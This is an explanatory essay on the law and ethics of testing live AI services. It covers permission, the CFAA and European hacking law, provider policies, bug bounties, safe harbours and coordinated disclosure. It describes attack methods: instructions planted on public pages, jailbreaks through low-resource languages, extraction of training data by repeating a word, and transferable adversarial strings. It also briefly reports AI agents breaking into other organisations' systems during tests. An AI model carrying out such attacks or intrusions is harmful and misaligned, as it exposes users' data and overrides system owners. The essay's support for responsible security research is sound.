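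The agent receives the same refusal either way. The flood would also show whether the airline's actual limit and error message match the developer's assumptions, but the airline's documentation should give both, and the company's logs may already contain a real refusal that the developer can copy. If the developer still needs a load test, the airline can agree to a time and a maximum rate.

Both tests could run from a staging copy before a new version goes live, so a rule about the stage of deployment would treat them alike. But the proxy affects only the travel company, which has agreed to the test, while the flood uses up the airline's capacity.

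### Testing public services gently

Researchers sometimes have to test the real service, because a simulated one shows only the behavior its programmer expected. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, November 2026) examined how often public research APIs return a wrong answer that looks normal. The researchers sent live APIs queries containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Of 15 services, 11 handled at least one mistake silently, for example by ignoring the filter and counting every record. One count was 691 times too large.

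Dip and colleagues sent only read-only requests, about one a second, and used no login credentials or personal data. They injected faults only into test services on their own machines. In the main text, they do not mention asking the API owners for permission. But the owners invite the public to send queries, which amounts to permission for ordinary use, and any user might misname a filter by mistake.

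It would not stretch to unlimited use, which is why the rate matters. In a later experiment, seven AI models worked on tasks with nine of the live APIs, using six methods and two versions of the documentation, with 45 runs for each combination. That makes

7 × 6 × 2 × 45 = 3,780 runs.

If each run made five calls, the total would be 18,900 calls, which would take a little over five hours at one call a second. That is a modest load when spread over nine large databases, but the same harmless queries could crash a small server if they were all sent to it at once.

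### What the stage of deployment adds

In both rows of the table of four cases, permission separates the acceptable tests from the unacceptable ones. Netflix's experiments come at a later stage of deployment than Zhou and colleagues' and need far more care, but they are just as legitimate. So whether a test is acceptable depends mostly on permission, provided that everyone whose property the test uses has given it and that the tester doesn't treat one owner's agreement as consent to serious harm to others.

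The stage of deployment mainly affects how much can go wrong and whether it can be fixed. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) describes a tool that breaks a cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, to see how well an AI agent repairs it. Every injected fault comes with code that reverses it when the test ends. In a staging environment with no outside connections, that may be all the cleanup needed. In a live booking system, the same code could restore the server but could not give back a seat that a traveller lost in the meantime.

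"Pre-deployment only" is a sensible default for a tool whose author cannot check who is using it or how carefully, but it puts the ethical boundary in the wrong place. A better rule would require authorisation at every stage. Tests in production would also need a limit on how many users they can affect, a condition for stopping, and an engineer on duty to make sure they stop.

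## When is testing without permission a crime?

Testing another company's system without permission can be wrong, or a breach of contract, without being a crime. Most hacking laws contain separate offences for getting into a computer without permission and for damaging it or stopping it from working. Prosecutors usually also have to prove that the person had certain knowledge or intent.

Suppose a researcher with no connection to the travel company wants to test its booking agent. The researcher could pay for an ordinary account and send the agent hundreds of reworded requests, put an instruction on a public web page that the agent might read, or send so much traffic that bookings start to fail. The law is clearest about the excessive traffic and least clear about the planted instruction.

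### Access and damage in American law

The main federal hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which covers practically every computer connected to the internet. One of its offences is to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation one has, and obtain information from it. The damage offences are separate. The official text, which the government publishes on govinfo, covers anyone who:

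- knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation;
- intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage;
- intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and causes damage and loss, even without recklessness.

"Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a system or its data, so overloading a website can count as damage even if nothing on it has changed.

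The offence of sending something harmful doesn't require unauthorised access. The homebuilder Pulte Homes sued a labour union whose campaign of thousands of calls and emails had clogged its voicemail and email. In 2011 a federal appeals court allowed Pulte's claim for damage to go ahead but rejected its claim for unauthorised access, because anyone may call or write to a company.

As that case shows, victims can sue under the Act themselves, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year, so the travel company would not need a prosecutor to take up its case.

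### Gates that are up or down

The Act doesn't define "without authorization", and courts disagreed for years about whether using a computer for a forbidden purpose was a crime. The Supreme Court settled much of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence-plate database and searched it in return for money. By six votes to three, the court held that he had broken police rules but not the CFAA. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the majority's test, a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". Under this test, a person either can or can't enter a system, or an area within it, and their reason for entering doesn't matter.

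A password counts as a gate, but the court declined in a footnote to decide whether a contract or policy could also be one. The digital-rights group EFF called the footnote "a bit odd", since most of the opinion seems to be about technical barriers. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the law professor Orin Kerr had urged the court to adopt a technical test, and the court cited his work five times without settling the point. This is the ruling's most important gap for someone testing an AI agent, because a ban on testing usually appears only in the terms of service.

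The leading case on public web pages is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and continued after LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reconsider after *Van Buren*. Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* explained at the time that this gave the judges a chance to decide whether such a letter, or software that blocks automated visitors, is a gate. In April 2022 they again sided with hiQ, reasoning that a page anyone can view without logging in has no gate, so hiQ's visits were probably not "without authorization". That ruling was preliminary, and hiQ later lost the case. The trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

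A cease-and-desist letter has more legal force when a system requires a login. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, and that the company violated the CFAA by continuing after it received a cease-and-desist letter.

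### The promise to good-faith researchers

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. The policy, titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, takes its definition of such research from a copyright rule. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to anyone, and use the findings mainly to make that class of devices or services, or their users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the person calls it research.

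The policy also bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a web service open to the general public. This includes paid and free services where people register without human intervention, so it would cover most accounts with a travel company's agent. Once the company has clearly revoked permission in writing and the researcher has received and understood the message, the department treats the researcher as unauthorised.

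The words "security flaw" may not cover everything an AI researcher tests. Testing whether rewording makes an agent leak passport numbers is plainly security research, but testing whether it makes the agent book the wrong flight may be only a study of reliability. The second test is no more harmful, but it fits the definition less well, so the rule about terms of service may be more useful to a researcher running it than the promise about good faith.

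Neither gives anyone a legal right. The policy states that it only guides government lawyers and that defendants cannot rely on it in court. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that it has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA or on state hacking laws. A company can still sue over research that the Justice Department would not prosecute.

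The policy has outlasted a change of administration. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted its requirements as current in October 2026. But the government's priorities have shifted. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). An executive order cannot create a new offence, but this one could make prosecutors more willing to bring charges in borderline cases.

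### When an agent does the accessing

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and sued. A trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon, but the appeals court lifted the order.

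The court's reasoning, set out in Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), depends on how the software works. The browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, partly because Amazon's theory could have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

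The judges limited their ruling to these facts and to the meaning of "access". They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the case went back to the trial court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the decision in place in September.

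The ruling suggests that a researcher who directs an agent to run a test counts as the person accessing the system, and that responsibility does not shift to the agent or, in a setup like Comet's, to its supplier.

Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody told the AI agent to break in. During 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that the FBI had not announced any investigation of these break-ins as of late September. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models in order to commit crimes. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit and helped develop its policy on good-faith research, said that the Computer Fraud and Abuse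 Act, as written, was not the charge to consider. The law requires intent, and no human at these companies had asked for a break-in.

Some lawyers disagree. Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that after several such incidents a company can no longer claim it didn't know what its agents might do. Cohen and colleagues think that a company which switches off safeguards and leaves a connection to the outside could be liable for recklessly causing damage. They point to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across the internet without further direction. But that offence requires intentional access without authorisation as well as reckless damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the AI companies say they intended nothing of the kind.

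State officials have turned to other laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). In November 2026 California sued the company, alleging that its failure to contain its agents was a public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order and penalties of $2,500 per violation (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has reported.

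### Britain: no defence for researchers

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a broader access offence than the CFAA. A person commits it by causing a computer to perform any function with the intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. They need not succeed or have any particular computer in mind. The maximum sentence is two years. A separate offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about impairing it.

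The Act makes no allowance for good motives. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal, became suspicious of its website and ran a quick test on it. A London court convicted him in 2005. He had done no damage, and the judge expressed regret but fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs.

Security companies have campaigned for a legal defence for years. Members of the House of Lords proposed one while Parliament was debating the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but Parliament did not adopt it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defence for researchers who find and report flaws within set safeguards. This was a change of attitude, but he did not publish a draft, so it was unclear whether the safeguards would suit tests of AI agents. Researchers cannot rely on a defence until Parliament passes one.

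### The European Union: a minimum and some exceptions

Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states, at a minimum, to criminalize intentional access "without right" that gets past a security measure, and intentional acts that seriously hinder or interrupt a system. They may exempt minor cases. Conduct is "without right" if neither the owner nor another rights holder nor national law allows it. Under the directive's preamble, breaking terms of service should not be enough on its own for criminal liability, which is close to the American prosecutors' policy.

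Member states can therefore protect researchers by permitting certain tests in national law. Belgium did so in February 2023 and tightened the reporting deadlines in 2024. Portugal followed in December 2025.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find flaws and improve security, with no gain beyond normal pay |
| Conduct | Nothing beyond what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw | Nothing beyond what is necessary; no denial-of-service attacks, phishing, malware or password theft |
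| Reporting | Brief notice to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediate report to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre |
| Afterwards | No publication unless the centre agrees | Confidentiality, and deletion of the data within ten days of the repair |

Both laws suit a researcher who finds one flaw on one website. Someone who sends an agent 1,000 reworded requests and gets 30 bad answers may have found 30 flaws, one flaw or none, and it is unclear when the Belgian 24-hour period begins. A researcher who wants to publish a comparison of ten companies' agents might need the centre's agreement for each flaw in it. Each law also removes only its own country's penalties, so a researcher in Brussels whose test reaches a server in Virginia still has to consider the CFAA.

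Germany does not yet exempt people from prosecution for accessing a system without permission to find and report a flaw. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for looking into a database with a password that a software company had left readable in its program. The database held the details of about 700,000 shoppers. An appeal court upheld the conviction. In November 2024 the justice ministry circulated a draft law that would have created an exemption where the access was necessary to find and report the flaw. The governing coalition collapsed the same month, and the draft did not become law. In its 2025 agreement, the next coalition again promised legal certainty for security researchers.

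### Reworded requests through a paid account

A researcher who pays for an account and asks the travel agent for the cheapest flight to Paris in 300 different ways is fairly safe under criminal law, because the company granted access by selling the account. American federal prosecutors have said that they won't bring a case solely for violating terms of service, and the EU directive's preamble supports a similar approach. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract. English law is less certain, because consent under the 1990 Act covers access "of the kind in question", and a prosecutor could argue that the company had consented to access by customers but not by testers.

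The legal position changes if the researcher persuades the agent to show another traveller's booking. The Justice Department gives access to someone else's account as an example of what it will still charge, but the person in that example gets past a barrier between accounts. Here the agent has permission to read every booking, and the only barrier may be the model's tendency to refuse. No court appears to have decided whether a refusal counts as a barrier. It could still be used against the researcher, because the Department's policy lets prosecutors treat a protective measure, even one that failed, as evidence that someone knew they were not allowed in.

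In 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued three competitors in cases that could have settled this question, but two ended without setting a precedent for other researchers. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accused Pathway Medical of violating the CFAA, among other laws, by attacking OpenEvidence's system. Pathway replied that the CFAA does not apply to public websites. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity bought Pathway, but kept the right to bring the claims again. OpenEvidence then settled with Veracity Health, which left only the suit against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt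 Injection* describes a complaint similar to the one against Pathway, alleging that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors and used prompts to draw out proprietary code.

### Instructions on a public page

People who write on their own web page are not accessing anyone else's computer. If a travel company's AI agent visits the page and follows an instruction there to add a harmless word to its answer, it is hard to find any damage, and a prosecution seems unlikely.

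If the instruction makes the agent send out a customer's data, lawyers could argue either way. The researcher's computer never contacted the company's, and the lack of direct contact helped the defendant in the Perplexity case. But the same court treated an agent as a tool of the person directing it, and while the agent obeys the planted text, that person is arguably the researcher. *Morris* makes it difficult to escape responsibility by saying that the software did the rest by itself. The British offence fits more easily because it covers anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get at data.

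The researcher also can't control which agents read a public page. A hospital's agent might read it even if the travel company's never does. Under the British Act, not having a particular computer in mind is no defence. The Belgian and Portuguese laws require the researcher to report promptly to the owner, whom the researcher may be unable to identify. No reported ruling appears to deal with such a planted instruction. A researcher can avoid these problems by building a copy of the agent and showing the page only to the copy.

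### Traffic heavy enough to cause failures

Deliberately overloading someone else's service is a crime in all these places. In the United States, the damage offence applies even if the sender had the right to use the service. A deliberate overload could hardly meet the American definition of good-faith research, which requires a method designed to avoid harm. The EU directive covers serious interruption of a system, and the Portuguese protection excludes denial-of-service attacks. In a British case decided in 2006, a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company with an email address agrees to receive ordinary messages, but not a flood sent to disrupt its system.

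The harder cases involve people who did not mean to cause a failure, and agents make such accidents easier. If each request to the travel agent sets off a booking's five calls to the airline, a script needs only

600 ÷ 5 = 120

requests a minute, or two a second, to use up the company's allowance of 600 airline calls and stop other customers from booking. Most websites would not notice that much traffic, and an outsider would have no way of knowing the airline's limit.

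In the United States, someone who accidentally causes damage through a valid account has probably not committed a federal offence, because the damage was unintentional and the access was authorised. In Britain, recklessness is enough if the act was unauthorised and the person knew it. A researcher who saw bookings begin to fail and kept the script running would risk conviction under British law, and would find it hard to persuade an American jury that the rest of the damage was an accident.

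## May outsiders test a deployed AI service?

A researcher who sends odd requests through an ordinary paid account is unlikely to face prosecution, but the provider can close the account or sue. Providers therefore decide most of what outsiders may test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, except where the company allows it. All four also pay outsiders to report certain other flaws.

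### Why test without an invitation?

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue for uninvited testing in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A great many people use these services, but the providers choose which risks to examine and which outsiders to invite. Invited testers who hope for more work have a reason to be lenient, and a company's own staff can't represent all its users. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, one of the paper's authors, and two colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which refused nearly all of them in English.

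Testing a copy avoids many legal problems, but outsiders can't copy closed models such as OpenAI's. A live service also contains more than the model. Longpre and colleagues point out that a refusal may come from the model, the website or a filter on the user's message, and an outsider often can't tell which. Many researchers instead test Meta's Llama models, which they can download and use without the risk of having an account closed. Their results may not hold for the products most people use.

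The fear of losing an account has some basis. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection, though they withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, costing the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues who had done such research, so it can't show how many others decided against it.

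### What uninvited tests can cost

An outsider who tests a live AI agent may harm its users, for example by making it reveal a traveller's booking. The outsider has seen private data, even if they delete it at once, and the company may have to work out whether the incident is a data breach it must report. HackerOne, a platform on which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws, says that some privacy laws leave this unclear and that authorising the research in advance may help.

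Tests also add noise to the records a company uses to spot real attacks. Suppose the travel company's filters flag 40 suspicious conversations a week, and its staff read them all. A researcher who sends 300 attack prompts raises the total to 340, so about 88% of what the staff read comes from the test. The staff may miss a real thief among the other 40, or tune the filters to the researcher's wording.

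The travel company could even lose access to the model behind its agent. If the agent runs on Anthropic's model Claude, the researcher's prompts reach Anthropic under the travel company's account, so Anthropic might suspect the company of the researcher's attack. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both its direct customers and the people who use products built on Claude, and it lets Anthropic limit or end access when it suspects a violation.

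An attacker who is caught can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on conduct, which people can check afterwards, so someone who harmed users or never reported the flaw would get none. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account bans, because a provider that waits to learn whether a user is honest may give an attacker more time. The provider also can't see whether someone who reported a flaw had already sold it.

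These risks depend heavily on the test, but a blanket ban treats all tests alike. Asking a chatbot 50 questions about medicine from one's own account puts hardly anyone at risk, while planting instructions where other people's AI agents will read them could harm people the researcher doesn't know.

### What the providers allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The second phrase could cover tests of OpenAI's own models or the use of those models to test someone else's system. The policies also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", so a researcher who wants to compare how often ten models give dangerous medical advice can't be sure which passage applies. OpenAI may grant exceptions case by case. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for its consumer products also forbid users to bypass safety measures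 or extract output automatically, which rules out most large tests through the ChatGPT website. Users who lose an account can appeal to OpenAI itself.

Anthropic forbids jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection "without prior authorization". Its policy allows security testing on systems that the tester owns or has permission to test, but only as an exception to the section on breaking into computers. The jailbreaking ban is in another section, so on a literal reading, the travel company's developer would need Anthropic's authorisation to try prompt injection on the company's own agent. Anthropic probably doesn't intend this, since customers need such tests to build a safe product, but it could easily clarify the policy.

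| | Bypassing safeguards | Bounties open to outsiders | Route for other safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned, with case-by-case exceptions (November 2026) | Security flaws; since March 2026, also hijacked agents and some other safety flaws | Red-team network and private bounties, by application |
| Anthropic | Banned without prior authorisation (November 2026) | Technical flaws in its systems, through HackerOne (May 2026) | Jailbreak bounty, by application |
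| Google | Banned outside its own testing programmes (2025) | Harmful actions and data leaks by its AI products, up to $30,000 (October 2025) | Feedback within the product, unpaid |
| Microsoft | Banned (since 2023) | Security flaws in its Copilot assistants, up to $30,000 (2025) | Grants of cloud access to selected academics (since 2023) |

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for ordinary security flaws, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a bounty for safety flaws. It covers text that hijacks another user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, as long as the attack works at least half the time. That threshold screens out flukes, but it also excludes some serious flaws. For example, an instruction planted on a web page might hijack only 30% of the agents that read it, which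 is below the threshold. If 1,000 people's agents read the page, about 300 will still obey the attacker.

The bounty excludes jailbreaks in general. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or repeat information easily found with a search engine, and it is hard to argue that anyone should pay for those. For more dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, OpenAI runs occasional private bounties that researchers apply to join. It also commissions tests from a network of outsiders it has vetted. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year.

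Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Accepted applicants get free access to a model and a set of dangerous biology questions to try to make it answer. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

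All these programmes are useful for finding flaws, but the company decides what they investigate. For example, a researcher who wants to publish how often each company's safeguards fail on prompts in Zulu has no obvious place to apply.

### Promises not to sue or suspend

A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow stated rules from legal action or account bans. Longpre and colleagues ask companies to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the first, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research into any behaviour of its system, including behaviour that its usage policy forbids. Under the second, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account.

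In return, the researchers would have to test only systems in scope, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details private for up to 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, because its promise would then be of little use to a researcher whose findings embarrassed the company.

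Longpre and colleagues suggest protecting researchers' accounts by having universities or non-profits vet researchers and give them access through traceable keys. The University of Michigan had already served as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, companies could offer a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. Vetting deals better with attackers who pose as researchers, because someone checks them before they get access, but it still fails if the company picks only friendly partners.

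After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety. In its bounty rules of July 2024, it promised protection for research on "model issues" if the research followed the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) was narrower. Anthropic promised not to sue over good-faith reports of technical flaws, but it kept the right to decide what counted as good faith and excluded adversarial testing of its models. It welcomed reports of jailbreaks at a separate address.

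HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January that its customers can adopt. Adopters treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some of their terms of service and support the researcher if somebody else sues. HackerOne adds that an adopter should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards. This meets Longpre and colleagues' main requirement for a legal safe harbour, but only where a company opts in. When Anthropic moved its disclosure programme to a new HackerOne page in May 2026, the old programme's record showed HackerOne's ordinary safe harbour as switched on and had no entry for the AI one.

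The promise also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. The travel company could therefore let researchers try to trick its booking agent, but it could not waive the model supplier's rules.

American copyright law was another possible source of protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one already covers good-faith security research. Petitioners asked for another to let researchers test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour.

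In October 2024 the Copyright Office advised against an exemption from section 1201 for this research, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but found that researchers' problems came mainly from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not change. It also doubted that many of the techniques, such as wording a prompt to get past a safeguard, violated section 1201. The refusal therefore did less damage than it might seem, though a clear exemption would protect researchers better than the Office's doubts do.

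| Measure | Who is protected | From what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour (proposed by Longpre and colleagues) | Good-faith researchers studying any behaviour of the system | Lawsuits by the company | Following its disclosure rules; the company is not the only judge |
| Technical safe harbour (same proposal) | The same researchers | Account penalties | The same, with outside vetting or a transparent appeal |
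| Anthropic's policy of 2025 | People who report technical flaws | Legal action by Anthropic | Good faith as Anthropic judges it; no adversarial testing of models |
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Researchers testing an adopter's AI systems | Legal action by the adopter and some of its terms | Good faith; only systems in scope that the adopter owns or controls |
| Copyright exemption (refused) | Nobody | It would have covered claims under section 1201 | None |

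No company can promise immunity from criminal law, which only governments can change.

### Reporting a flaw step by step

Most of these promises require *coordinated disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time. It usually goes like this:

1. The researcher confirms that the flaw exists, doing no more than that requires, and stops.
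2. The researcher sends the company a private report with the steps needed to reproduce the flaw and any plans to publish. Anthropic promised to acknowledge such reports within three business days.
3. The company reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is.
4. The company repairs it, and customers install the repair if they run the software themselves.
5. The researcher publishes the details, normally with credit from the company.

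The process needs a deadline, because a company that can postpone publication indefinitely has little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied a 90+30-day rule since 2021. The company has 90 days to release a repair. If it does so in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the repair, so that users have time to install it. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes on day 90, although it can allow 14 extra days when a repair is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already using, the company gets seven days instead of 90.

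Some AI companies keep more control than this over the disclosure of flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's rules of July 2024 required researchers to stay silent until its security team authorised publication, which the team aimed to do within 90 days. When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, its policy allows it to publish without the vendor's agreement if, for example, the vendor has not acted diligently. That rule is sensible, and outsiders who report flaws to OpenAI could reasonably ask for the same one.

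### An uninvited review that led to a repair

In 2026 three employees of Security Research Labs (SRLabs), a German security firm, examined a large organisation's public AI assistant without being asked. Rehme, Piontek and Marx explain in *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI* that the assistant's web page contained the address of the server behind it. They sent that server one malformed request. Somebody had left a debugging mode on, so the server replied with an error page that included the administrator's name and password.

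The testers logged in with them and could then read every conversation with the assistant and change its settings. They also found working access tokens that belonged to users, and used one to run a sample query on the organisation's staff directory, which held millions of accounts. The testers reported these problems, and the organisation fixed them before the testers published their findings.

The review probably protected many people, but the testers went further than they needed to. The error page was enough for a report, since any competent engineer would understand the danger of a published administrator password. The testers instead logged in and then used somebody's token, entering accounts without permission, which could be a crime in many countries even though they meant well. Under Anthropic's policy, for comparison, researchers were to exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to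 prove it.

SRLabs doesn't name the organisation, so outsiders can't check the story, and the firm sells this kind of testing. It does describe the review as "unsolicited" on its *AI Security* page and warns that one case can't show how common such flaws are. The flaw also had little to do with AI. The organisation could switch off the debugging mode, change the password and cancel the tokens, and then check that the attack no longer worked.

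### Why AI flaws fit this process badly

A jailbreak seldom has a definite fix. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers, the shared public identifiers used to track software flaws.

In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word for ever, it eventually began to recite passages from its training data, some of which contained people's contact details. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 passages. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. Soon afterwards, ChatGPT began to treat such requests as a possible violation of its terms. This blocked the attack but, as the researchers had warned of such patches, left the memorised data in the model, so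 someone could look for another way to extract it.

Companies can go beyond blocking single phrases by retraining a model or adding filters that catch a whole family of attacks. Neither has as clear an endpoint as a software patch, so it is hard to say when the 90 days have served their purpose. The extra 30 days are also a poor fit. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can update every user at once, so nobody needs a month to install anything, while people who download a model may keep using old copies for years.

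A single jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small open models to find strings of odd characters that bypassed safeguards. Some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and occasionally on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic asks researchers who find a jailbreak like this to report it to each company separately. Suppose a researcher tells four companies, and three add a good filter within 20 days while the fourth does nothing. Publishing on day 90 puts the fourth company's users at risk, but staying silent keeps them from learning that their provider ignored a warning.

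Confidentiality agreements can keep researchers from warning other companies about a shared flaw. Anthropic said in its disclosure policy that it would never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But the non-disclosure terms of its jailbreak bounty contain no such exception, so a participant whose jailbreak also works on Google's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn Google. Adding the exception would do Anthropic little harm, because it could still forbid participants to publish.

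*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and more than thirty others, proposes a standard report form for AI flaws. The form would record which version of a system failed, how to reproduce the failure and who else might be affected. Providers would accept reports of any kind of flaw, including jailbreaks and bias, and would give legal protection to researchers who followed published rules. A central office would pass each report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw, so researchers would not have to find a contact at each one.

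Ordinary software already has a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports between researchers and software companies for decades. An AI version could also set one publication date for everybody and take the blame when a slow company complained. It would need very good security, since it would hold working attacks on many companies' models before those companies had fixed the flaws.

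## What did research on live systems without consent teach?

Coordinated disclosure covers what a researcher does after finding a flaw, but not whether the researcher should have asked for consent before testing. Several research groups tested live systems, and the people who run or use them, without asking. Objections to their studies led to rules that other researchers now have to follow.

### Flawed patches for Linux

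In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tested whether the developers of the Linux kernel would notice a harmful change to their code. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the kernel's maintainers, who review it and decide whether to accept it. The study was close to fault injection because Wu and Lu put known faults into a working review process.

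Wu and Lu (2020) explained their method in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*. They looked for code that was one step away from a serious flaw. For example, a function might fail to release a piece of memory when it should, which is a minor bug that wastes memory. A patch that adds the release stops the waste, but if the function goes on using the memory afterwards, an attacker may be able to exploit it. Wu and Lu prepared three bad patches of under five lines each, and a correct version of each. They planned to email each bad patch, wait for a maintainer to write that it looked good, then immediately point out the flaw and supply the correct version.

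Wu and Lu sent the patches from Gmail accounts under false names. The maintainers didn't know they were part of an experiment, and Wu and Lu later apologised for the time they lost on reviews. If a bad patch had got through, it could also have put Linux users at risk.

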